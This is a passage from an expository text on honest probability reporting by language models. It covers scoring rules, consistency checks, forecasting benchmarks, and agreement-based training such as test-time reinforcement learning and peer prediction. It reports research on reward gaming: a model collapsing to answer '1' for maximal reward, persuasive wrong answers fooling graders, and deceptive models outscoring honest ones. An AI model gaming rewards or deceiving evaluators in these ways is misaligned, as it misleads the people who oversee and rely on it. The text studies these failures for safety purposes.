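
Waghmare and Ziegel give a version of the theorem that is closer to what happens in training. A model sees an input and states a probability, and its score is averaged over an unlimited supply of questions. Under a strictly proper rule, the model gets the highest average only if it states, for each input, how often the event happens given that input. The best report is therefore a frequency in the data, whether or not the model believes anything.

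Real training sets are limited. If a training set has 20 questions about medieval law and the model happens to get 15 right, training pushes its confidence on such questions towards 75%, even if it would get only 60% right in the long run. Training can also stop well short of the report that minimizes the loss. In one case, training with the same proper loss left one model almost calibrated and another badly overconfident.

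A model can also score well without assessing its individual answers. Suppose it gets 90% of geography questions and 40% of chemistry questions right. If it states 90% for every geography answer and 40% for every chemistry answer, it is perfectly calibrated, even though it only has to recognise the subject to do this.

### A belief, or only a well-scored report?

The argument for calling a model's stated probability a belief is that we judge people's beliefs by the same kind of evidence. We say a forecaster believes rain is 70% likely because she says so, gives a dry day a 30% chance, takes an umbrella and lowers her estimate when the clouds clear. If a model gives other answers that fit its stated probability, acts on it and revises it in response to evidence, it's hard to say what else a belief would need.

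A stated probability that scores well may not be truthful, because the reward acts on the written number. Training could produce a number that has little to do with how the model chooses its answers or actions. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells auditing tools for AI agents, had 56 agents bet on World Cup football matches and logged their reasoning. It reports that in 24% of bets, the agents acted against the outcome their own reasoning most supported. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an unlikely result can be a good bet at the right price. For example, a ticket with a 30% chance of paying a dollar is worth buying at 20 cents. The company also reports that 68% of the agents would have ended up with more money if they had sized their bets to match their stated probabilities. That suggests a gap between what most agents wrote and what they did, though people have such gaps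 too.

It therefore seems better to treat belief as a matter of degree. The more of the following checks a stated probability passes, the more reason there is to call it a belief, but it could pass any one of them without being a belief.

### Questions the model has not seen

The basic check is to score the model on questions that were not in its training data. A good result shows that the model did more than memorise which training answers were right. The developer should use a proper score, because calibration alone is too weak a test.

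Like the forecaster who always says 30%, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated. Its mean squared error (the Brier score with the sign reversed, so lower is better) is

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

Now suppose another model states 90% for 62.5% of its answers and 10% for the rest, and is right 90% and 10% of the time respectively. It is also right 60% of the time overall and is just as well calibrated, but its mean squared error is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 in both groups. A user can rely on the answers it gives 90% and check the others, whereas the first model's stated probabilities don't help the user choose which to check.

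The difference of 0.15 is the variance of the second model's stated probabilities. Any calibrated model with overall success rate b has a mean squared error of b(1 − b) minus the variance of its stated probabilities. Calibration alone therefore doesn't show how well those probabilities distinguish the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

A more informative forecast can look worse calibrated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes forecasting whether each of 100 cardinals in a conclave will become Pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. One of her five 10% forecasts came true, so she looks miscalibrated. But her mean squared error is 0.0085, lower than the first forecaster's 0.0099.

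Proper scores can also mislead when many questions depend on the same event. Suppose a test has 100 questions that will all turn out "yes" if one party wins an election and "no" if the other does, and each party has an even chance. A model that truthfully states 50% has a mean squared error of 0.25 whoever wins. A model that assumes one party will win, and answers with certainty, has an error of 0 if that party wins and 1 if it loses. If developers test many models that assume different winners, the top-ranked model will probably be one that guessed correctly. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the result.

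### New kinds of question

A model that has learned which subjects are easy will pass a calibration test on the same subjects. Questions of a different kind are a harder test, and RLCR's calibration was much worse on them.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a similar problem with conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the article thought the systems were still worse than the best human forecasters at conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement.

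A developer can check whether a model's confidence still matches its accuracy on a new kind of question. If it doesn't, the confidence was probably tied to features of the old questions. A match gives the developer evidence about one more kind of question. The check requires known answers, so it can't cover questions that nobody will ever be able to answer.

### Three numbers that may disagree

Researchers can compare a language model's stated confidence with the probability it gave each token, or piece of text, as it wrote the answer. They can also ask the same question many times and compare the stated confidence with how often the model gives that answer.

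Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in 70 of 100 runs and Sydney in the other 30, but states 95% confidence every time. The two answers can't both be right, so at least 30 of the 100 statements are badly overconfident. A user can detect this without knowing the right answer.

In other cases, an honest model's numbers should differ. Suppose the evidence available to the model makes "Lyon" 60% likely to be right and "Dijon" 30%. A model trained to give correct answers does best by always writing "Lyon". Its answer frequency is then 100% and its token probability is nearly 100%, but its honest confidence is 60%. The frequency measures how likely the model is to write an answer, not how likely the answer is to be true. Many systems also have a setting that makes them favour the most likely tokens, and changing it changes the frequency without changing the evidence available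 to the model.

Agreement between these measures can also mislead. If most of the training text repeats a popular mistake, the model may write it in 90% of runs, give it a high token probability and state 90% confidence. Token probabilities are also split between different wordings of the same answer. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" start with different tokens, so the user has to add up the probabilities of all answers that mean the same thing.

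A fairer comparison fixes the answer before measuring either number. The user shows the model the claim "Canberra is the capital of Australia", asks whether it is true, and compares the token probability of "yes" with the confidence the model states for that claim. Both numbers are about whether the same claim is true, so a large gap between them needs explaining.

### Logical consistency

If a model gives an event 50% and its negation 60%, we can tell before the outcome is known that at least one number is wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten checks for inconsistencies like this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They asked the model each question separately, because a model that sees both the event and its negation can subtract one answer from 100%.

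They measure inconsistency by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. For an event with stated probability p and a negation with stated probability n, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)).

The measure is zero when p + n = 1. For 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, which was the threshold for failing. For 89% and 1%, whose sum is also ten points from 100%, it is about 0.057. The measure is stricter near 0 and 100% because it comes from the logarithmic score.

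In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of pairs made from questions on forecasting sites and 52% of those made from news articles. By August 2026, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%. This is the impression of a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, not a measurement.

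Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation check, which requires the probabilities of P and not-P to add up to 100%. So does a model that reports 30% whenever it should report 70%, and vice versa. A check on conditional probabilities is harder for such models to pass, because it requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability that both happen. A model that always answers 50% fails this check, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

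This may be why the conditional check was a better guide to accuracy. Across the models tested, its violations had a correlation of 0.92 with squared error on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from the news. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The comparison included only a handful of models, though, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

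Paleka and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more accurate by making them more consistent. They asked it related questions and adjusted its answers until they were consistent with each other. For example, if it gave 50% to an event and 60% to the event not happening, the adjusted probabilities would be about 45% and 55%. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. A developer who trains a model on a consistency check therefore can't keep using that check as evidence of accuracy.

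Consistency checks are most useful when outcomes are far away. The same study includes 3,000 checks on questions that won't resolve until 2028.

### Rewording

A truthful probability should stay the same when only the wording of the question changes. In the same tests, o1-mini failed this check on 56% of question pairs from forecasting sites and 53% of those from the news. For answers near 50%, a pair failed if the two probabilities differed by more than ten percentage points.

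Some of that may be random variation, because a model can give different numbers when it answers the same question twice. The tester should ask the question several times in its original wording, then reword it and see whether the answers vary more. If a model gives answers from 68% to 72% under one wording and from 40% to 45% under another, the wording is affecting the number. The tester can also add a sentence that gives no evidence, such as "I'm fairly sure this is true", to see whether the model's probability moves towards the user's opinion.

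A probability that stays the same when the question is reworded may still be wrong. A model that answers 60% to every question will give the same number under any rewording, so a tester should also check that the number changes when the evidence changes.

### When the answer key is wrong

Most of these checks compare a model's stated probabilities with labels for what happened or which answers are right. If the labels are faulty, a strictly proper rule rewards the model for predicting those labels.

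Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, in either direction. An event with a true probability of 99% then gets the label "yes" with probability

0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out that under the logarithmic score, a forecaster can gain by avoiding extreme probabilities when questions may be resolved incorrectly. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster who believes an event is 99% likely gets the best expected score by reporting 94.1%. Even for a certain event, the best report is 95%. As evidence of such errors, Paleka and colleagues cite disputed resolutions on the betting site Polymarket and an error rate of 1% to 5% when a search-based AI system decided how questions had turned out.

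#### Graders that a model can persuade

Random grading errors make the scores noisier, but errors that a model can cause are worse. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong answers that are argued persuasively. If half the model's answers are right and it argues persuasively for the wrong ones, the grader accepts 77.5% of all its answers. A model that states 77.5% confidence then looks perfectly calibrated, although only half its answers are right.

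The usual reward, correctness minus the Brier penalty, makes this worse. When the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is the square of the probability of a good mark. Persuasion raises it from 0.25 to 0.60 in this example, so training favours persuasive errors.

Using a language model as the grader doesn't remove the problem. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) found that model judges did worse than random guessing when evaluating deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. They propose comparing models' answers with one another instead. Without such comparisons, a developer needs at least some questions whose answers come from a source the model's arguments can't influence, such as a measurement or a formal proof.

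#### Leaked answers

The safest way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have not happened yet, but results can take months. Developers therefore often ask about past events and try to restrict the model to what people knew at the time. Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe several ways the answer can still reach the model.

The choice of test questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a question written in 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can infer that the answer is "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could have confirmed a "yes" yet. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set had this kind of flaw, as did at least 10% in another. Testers can avoid it by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

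Search engines can also leak later information. A search for the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, restricted to pages from before the announcement, returned a page that mentioned the prize. Even correctly dated pages can give hints, because today's search engines rank them using what became important later. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute.

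A model's training data may extend past the cutoff its developer states. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no knowledge of a 2023 meeting between Biden and Xi. When the instructions gave the cutoff as November, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues can't rule out a lucky guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

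A model that remembers an outcome and reports 98% isn't being dishonest, but its score is a poor guide to how well it will predict future events. Suppose its mean squared error would be 0.10 if it remembered none of the outcomes. If it remembers a tenth of them, its measured error will be about 0.09. A difference this small can determine whether models or people score better.

### Cutting free text into claims

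A scoring rule requires a list of possible outcomes, which ordinary prose doesn't usually specify. Suppose a model writes that a bridge opened in 1932, that a named engineer designed it and that it is the longest in the country, then adds "confidence: 80%". That could mean an 80% chance that all three statements are right, or an 80% chance for each statement. These readings differ because even if each statement had a 90% chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all three were right would be only about 73%.

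Before a text can be scored, someone has to split it into claims that are each true or false on their own. For example, "It is the longest in the country" becomes "The bridge is the longest road bridge in the country by total length, as of January 2026". The model then gives a probability for each claim, a grader checks each claim against a source, and the scoring rule applies as usual. Predictions also need a date and a rule for deciding the outcome. In the consistency study, each question has a title, detailed resolution criteria and a resolution date. A vague prediction like "the economy will struggle" can't be scored until it is replaced with a specific claim, such as one about official growth figures.

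Splitting a paragraph into claims can distort the score. Suppose a paragraph has three claims, each with a 70% chance of being right. If the model reports 70% for each, the expected squared error is 0.21 per claim. If it adds three obviously true claims at 100% confidence, such as that a bridge crosses something, the average falls to 0.105, although its estimates for the original claims are no better. Repeating one safe claim in different words also lowers the average. A tester can prevent this by fixing the claims in advance, or by removing trivial and duplicate ones before scoring.

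### How AI forecasters compare with people

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as expert humans on the main public tests.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses questions about events whose outcomes are not yet known. Some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates others from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* ranked superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, ahead of every model. The superforecasters' mean squared error, adjusted for difficulty, was 0.081. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that their lead was 0.017 and extrapolated that models would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

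In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The one-sided p-value for the difference was 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy, but they don't rule out a modest lead for either side. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first time any model had done so.

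The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the systems have answered different ones since, so the result depends on the adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that developers now know how the database questions work and can prepare for them. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the firm quotes a forecaster's warning that, with many systems tested every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but these objections are sound. The institute acknowledges the first and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Paleka, Goel and colleagues also point out that, on market questions, a system can match the human crowd by finding the market's current price and copying it.

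Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions. It launched its FutureEval benchmark in February 2026 and projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots did against ten professionals. A score of 0 means the bots and the professionals did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

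| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant lead for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer difference is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the previous season. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the result applies only to the best systems.

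In the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, an AI won for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs were second and fifth, and humans were third and fourth. One season's ranking is weaker evidence than the FutureEval comparison, because luck matters more for individual places than for team averages.

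Many leading systems combine several models. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to produce the final number. That number can be very accurate without being the stated confidence of any one model. A tester can still check the whole system for accuracy, consistency and stability when questions are reworded, but there may be no single set of token probabilities to compare the final number with.

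## Rewarding AI models for agreeing with one another

To check a model's probabilities, a developer needs some answers that the model can't influence. Many questions have no such answers, so some developers train models by rewarding agreement instead. In the simplest version, one model answers the same question many times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the model's most common answer and 0 if it doesn't.

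### One model voting on its own answers

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this test-time reinforcement learning because it trains the model on the test questions without the correct answers. The model writes 64 answers to each question, a program finds the most common one, and training uses 32 of the answers.

Training raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in maths, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American maths competition. Its average over three maths tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. After training, a single answer from the model was right more often than the original model's majority vote, so the model learned more than how to reproduce that vote. As its answers improved during training, the votes it trained on improved too.

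The method sometimes lowered scores. On GPQA alone, the same model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Mistral-Nemo went from solving 0.8% of the AIME problems to solving none. On a maths test with five levels of difficulty, a smaller Qwen model gained 45 percentage points on the easiest level but 17 on the hardest.

The method worked on AIME even though the early votes were right on only 37% of problems. Zuo and colleagues explain that 92% of the rewards still matched those an answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers were scattered, with the most common answer making up only 16.6% of the total. When the vote was wrong, most wrong answers therefore differed from it and earned 0, as they would have with an answer key.

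The 92% is less impressive than it sounds because the model got only about 13% of its answers right. A program that gave every answer a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. When the vote is wrong, the few incorrect rewards do the most harm, because every right answer earns 0 and the most common wrong answer earns 1.

### Why the most popular answer takes over

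*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyzes how rewarding agreement changes a model's answers to a single question. In the simplest case, an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it. An answer becomes more common if that probability is above the average for all samples, and rarer if it is below.

Suppose a model is rewarded when two of its samples agree, and it answers "12" in 50% of samples, "15" in 40% and "18" in 10%. Two samples agree with probability 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. An answer of "12" matches another sample with probability 0.5, which is above this average, so training makes "12" more common. "15" and "18" match with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, so they become less common. This continues until every answer is "12", even if the correct answer is "15".

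Developers try to prevent this with exploration, which is any addition to training that keeps the answers varied. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes how the answers rank in popularity. If it is too weak, the model almost always settles on whichever answer was most popular at the start. If it is strong enough, the model still gives the right answer some of the time, but can't come to give it more often than a wrong answer that started out more popular. In their test on a set of maths problems, a bonus for rare answers made it more likely that at least one of 32 answers was right, but made a single answer less likely to be right.

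Taking more samples doesn't help either. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the noise in a small vote from the error that remains with any number of votes. If a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 55%, the majority answer among 101 samples is wrong about 84% of the time, and among 1,001 samples it is wrong 99.9% of the time. Nobody can tell from the votes alone whether the more common answer is right, so Wang and colleagues only try to limit the effects of the noise.

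The developer needs information from outside the vote to correct a popular error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it more popular, and uses checks by external tools to break it.

### When every answer became 1

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used almost the same reward for longer and on more questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 maths problems, sampling 32 answers from the model for each, and tested it on other problems. At first its accuracy rose about as fast as that of a model trained with the correct answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the other model's final performance, and then collapsed.

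After 1,200 steps, the model replied to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer "1". This earns the maximum reward because the answers always agree. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

Some runs did not collapse. Training was stable on past AIME problems, and on an easier set of maths problems for up to two passes through the data. It was also stable on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, although the model ended up giving the same answer to a given problem nearly every time. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that the small number of problems helped. This kind of training compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing more from a problem once all its answers agree. In a large set, there are more problems on which its answers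 still differ, so training continues to change the model.

They tried three remedies:

- They held back 1% of the problems, about 174, together with their answers, and stopped training when accuracy on these peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step.
- They took the votes from the original model instead of the one in training, so the target couldn't drift. This kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also separates the reward from the current model, and adds a comparison between different views of the same data.
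- They trained on only the easiest third of the problems. The model didn't collapse in three passes, even when they chose the problems by how often its answers agreed, which requires no answer key. But the reward was soon around 0.9, so there may have been too little left to learn for a collapse to start. Longer training might still cause one.

#### Is this an uninformative equilibrium?

A model that writes "1" for every problem has reached the same kind of uninformative equilibrium as two ESP game players who type "a" for every image. If a model instead always gives the same wrong answer to one problem but gives other answers to other problems, its answers still depend on the question, and they may be right for many of the other problems.

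One of the equations that Hwang and Hwang derive for a model's answers is the same as a 1985 equation for a population playing a pure coordination game, in which payoffs depend only on whether players match.

But a model can reach the constant answer without strategic reasoning. In the card game, Clara and Hugo each worked out what the other would report and adjusted their own reports. A model in training doesn't need information about other samples, because each update makes rewarded answers more likely, and repeated updates can lead to the constant answer.

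A model also differs from human players in that it uses the same weights to answer every question. On a hard problem where the answers are scattered, a few samples of "1" may win the vote. Rewarding them can make the model more likely to answer "1" in general, so "1" wins more votes on other problems. Human players who agree on "1" for one image don't become more likely to type it for the next. This mechanism is a guess, but it fits the earlier collapse on harder problems.

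### Mistakes that different models share

Using several models instead of one may help because different models may make different mistakes, but they also make many of the same ones. Language models learn from overlapping text, and if that text repeats a popular misconception, two models may both give it as their answer. Each model's answer then predicts the other's well, as if the misconception were common knowledge. In Waggoner and Chen's theory, however, common knowledge can't be false, because a participant's information never rules out the true state of the world.

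Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". Both are right on 80% of the questions and give the same wrong answers on the other 20%, wrongly answering "yes" as often as "no". Then one of them learns the right answers to that 20%. The table shows that model's average reward per question if it keeps giving its old answers, and if it corrects them while the other model doesn't.

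| Reward | Keeps the shared mistakes | Corrects them alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for matching the other model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mutual information between the two models' answers | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 1 for matching an answer key | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Rewarding agreement therefore trains the better-informed model to return to its mistakes. Neither model gains by correcting them first, although each would receive 1.00 again if both corrected them at the same time.

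Rewarding mutual information, as the better peer-prediction methods do, has the same problem here. This is consistent with the theorems, which show that a participant does best to report her signal honestly, whatever it is. They don't cover which signal a model will learn to use. If a model can produce both the correct answer and the common one, training favours whichever better predicts the other models' answers, just as reviewers could earn more by judging kettles on their colour.

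### Peer Elicitation Games

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had one model answer questions and three others judge whether the answers were right. They based each judge's reward on the other judges' verdicts, because rewarding a judge for agreeing with the model that wrote the answer would encourage it to approve mistakes.

The payment compares two judges over two separate batches of questions. In each batch, let a be the number of answers that both call right, d the number that both call wrong, and b and c the numbers on which they disagree in either direction. The batch's score is

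ad − bc,

and the payment is the product of the two batches' scores. If two judges both approve two answers and both reject two others, the score is 4. If they approve all four, it is 0, so indiscriminate approval earns nothing. With two questions per batch, this is the four-task mutual information method.

As in that method, a judge maximizes its expected reward by giving honest verdicts, whatever the other judges do, if the questions are alike and each judge treats them all the same way. Chen and colleagues also assume that the judges' opinions are independent given the truth, and defend this by pointing out that the models run separately. But two copies of the same model make the same mistakes even on separate computers, and models with overlapping training data may share some mistakes. The method can then reward a shared error, as in the example of the two models.

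#### How much the judges' errors overlapped

The judges were two DeepSeek models and one Qwen model, each with about 7 billion parameters. Over ten rounds of the game, a program adjusted the probabilities of their verdicts to increase their rewards, without retraining the models. The tests were ARC, which has an easy and a hard set of school science questions, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

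The published accuracies also allow a rough check on how often the models were wrong together. The table compares the accuracy of their majority vote with how often at least two of the three models would have been right if their errors had been independent. The second figure is calculated from each model's own accuracy.

| Test | Vote before the game | If errors were independent | Vote after the game | If errors were independent |
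|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy | 84.2% | 89.2% | 91.8% | 97.9% |
| ARC, hard | 70.7% | 74.5% | 87.0% | 94.5% |
| MMLU | 50.8% | 50.6% | 70.7% | 76.7% |

Before the game, the vote was four or five percentage points less accurate on ARC than it would have been if the judges' errors were independent, and there was no gap on MMLU. Afterwards, the gap was six to eight points on every test. On the hard ARC questions, for example, the final vote was wrong 13% of the time, compared with 5.5% if the errors had been independent. Some overlap is natural because every model tends to miss the hardest questions, but the gap widened during the game, which suggests that the judges shared more of their remaining mistakes as they came to agree.

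The models also became more accurate, by more than the weaker ones could have gained by copying the strongest. On MMLU, the Qwen model on its own scored 62.7% before the game and 68.2% after it. According to the paper's figures, Qwen was the most accurate of the three models on these tests, although the text describes it as the weakest at the start. The best of the other methods compared reached 60.0% on MMLU and 78.0% on the hard ARC questions.

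On GPQA, the vote's accuracy rose from 9.2% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The game seems to have helped where the judges already knew a good deal, as with test-time reinforcement learning. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from this particular reward, because it did not test a version of the game in which the three judges simply earn points for matching one another.

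### Scoring an answer by what it helps to predict

Methods that use majority votes or determinants need short answers that a program can count. Qiu, Carroll and Allen's alternative to model judges also works for answers several hundred words long.

It uses three roles. One model's answer is the source, another's is the target, and a third model acts as the scorer. (Qiu and colleagues call the scorer the expert, but it may be much weaker than the models it scores.) The scorer first gives a probability to the text of the target answer having seen only the question, then again after reading the source answer. The source earns

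ln P(target given source) − ln P(target).

If reading the source raises the scorer's probability for the target from 20% to 60%, the source scores ln 3, or 1.10. If a misleading source lowers it from 20% to 10%, the source scores −0.69. The models being evaluated take turns as source and target, while the scorer is always a separate model. A model's final score is its average score as a source. If the scorer's probabilities are correct, the expected score is the mutual information between the two answers.

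This method relies on the idea that someone who understands a problem can help you predict what others will say about it, including their mistakes. Unlike a "yes" or "no", a full explanation might reveal where a less able model would go wrong, so the method could in principle give credit to the only model that is right.

The scorer can also be rewarded with the sum of the logarithmic scores of its two forecasts, which gives it a strict incentive to forecast honestly. This reward was unnecessary in the experiments because they used small scorers that hadn't been trained to deceive.

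#### The theorem and its shared prior

The main theorem assumes that all the models share a prior over one another's answers. Under this assumption, no model can raise its expected score by lying if the others are honest, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score than the honest one. Other equilibria may give the same expected scores, such as one in which every model swaps "yes" and "no" and the scorer expects the swap.

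Qiu and colleagues recognise that a shared prior is unrealistic for models with different training data, so in a second theorem they let the priors differ, as long as they all come from the same population of priors. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and scorers.

The theorem can require many participants and scorers. Suppose that a question has four possible answers, that learning one model's answer changes the probability of another's by a factor of at most 2.7, and that different priors also differ by at most that factor. The formula then requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 scorers to guarantee with 95% confidence that no model can gain more than 0.1 by lying. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem gives no guarantee for the main training experiment, which used four participants and one scorer.

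#### Training a model out of deception

In that experiment, the participants, four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, answered 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. One copy had instructions to deceive. The scorer had just 135 million parameters. The researchers used the answer keys only to measure the results.

They first trained a copy of the 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to favour the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on a model judge's verdicts recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

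The result is good evidence that rewards from a very small scorer can train a model to drop particular habits. It doesn't show that the method teaches a model anything new, because the model could already answer the questions correctly before the researchers trained it to hide the answers. The method had little effect on ordinary models that had not been trained to deceive.

#### Evaluating models larger than the scorer

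The evaluation used a 7-billion-parameter model to score Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Larger models tended to get higher scores, as expected if they give better answers.

The correlation between average score and accuracy across models and topics varied widely by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where less accurate models tended to score higher. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' priors differ less in science subjects.

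Peer prediction outperformed model judges when the models being scored were much larger than the scorer. It still separated honest from deceptive models more than 100 times the scorer's size, whereas model judges failed at much smaller gaps. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the scorer to a juror and the model being scored to a witness. A weak juror relies on the witness more than a strong juror who can work out the answer alone, so an honest account helps the weak juror more and a false one does more damage.

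A test of whether the scores predicted right answers, with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, shows the other side of this. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was right. (Correlations with right-or-wrong marks tend to be low even for useful scores.)

| Size of scorer or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36B | 0.10 | −0.01 |
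| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The 7B judge did best, and peer prediction with a 7B scorer favoured wrong answers. A developer who has a trustworthy judge of about the same ability as the models should therefore use that judge directly. Peer prediction is more useful when every available judge is much weaker than the models.

Even then, the choice of scorer matters, and larger scorers don't always do better. When an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions, a 0.5B scorer gave the honest copy the higher score 80% of the time, compared with 44% for a 3B scorer and 74% for a 7B scorer.

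#### When many of the models deceive

Both theorems concern one model that lies while the others are honest. With four participants, a 7B scorer gave a single deceptive model a lower score than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, it gave them higher scores than the honest ones. If most of the answers contain similar lies, another such lie helps to predict them.

A 0.36B scorer was more robust to deception. It still ranked the honest models higher when half the participants were deceptive, and gave mixed results when three of the four were. Even then, an honest model would on average have lowered its score by switching to deception. The incentive to stay honest can therefore remain when the ranking is unreliable, but a developer needs a reliable ranking to find the deceptive model.

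To test whether the method only rewards similarity to an honest majority, Qiu and colleagues used models from different families, and also a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback instead of instructions to lie. Weak scorers still did relatively well in both cases. But these models had no way to coordinate their lies, and the researchers leave collusion as an open problem.

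### Conditions for using agreement as a reward

A developer should choose models with different training data and from different companies where possible, because copies of one model add votes without adding much information. Models with different names can still make the same mistakes, so it helps to measure how often they do on questions with known answers. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on 4% of questions. If they are both wrong on 15%, the second model provides little check on the first.

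The reward should also compare answers across several questions, as Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment does for people. A model that writes "1" for every problem would then earn nothing. This wouldn't help when many models make the same mistake on one question, because their answers would match on that question and not on others.

Only known answers can correct those mistakes, and a few known answers may not be enough to change the incentive. Suppose the developer has an answer key for a random 5% of questions, the model can't tell which ones, and matching the other models on any other question earns 1 point. If all the models share a mistake, repeating it earns an average of 0.95 points. Correcting it earns an average of 0.05 times the reward for a right answer, so that reward would have to be more than 19 points for correcting the mistake to earn more.

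The developer can avoid such a large reward by not rewarding agreement on the other 95% of questions, but those questions then contribute nothing to training. It is easier to keep a small answer key out of the reward and use it to choose the scorer, measure shared errors and stop training when accuracy begins to fall. The key should include some hard questions and some common misconceptions, since a model can do well on easy questions while agreement is making it worse on the others.
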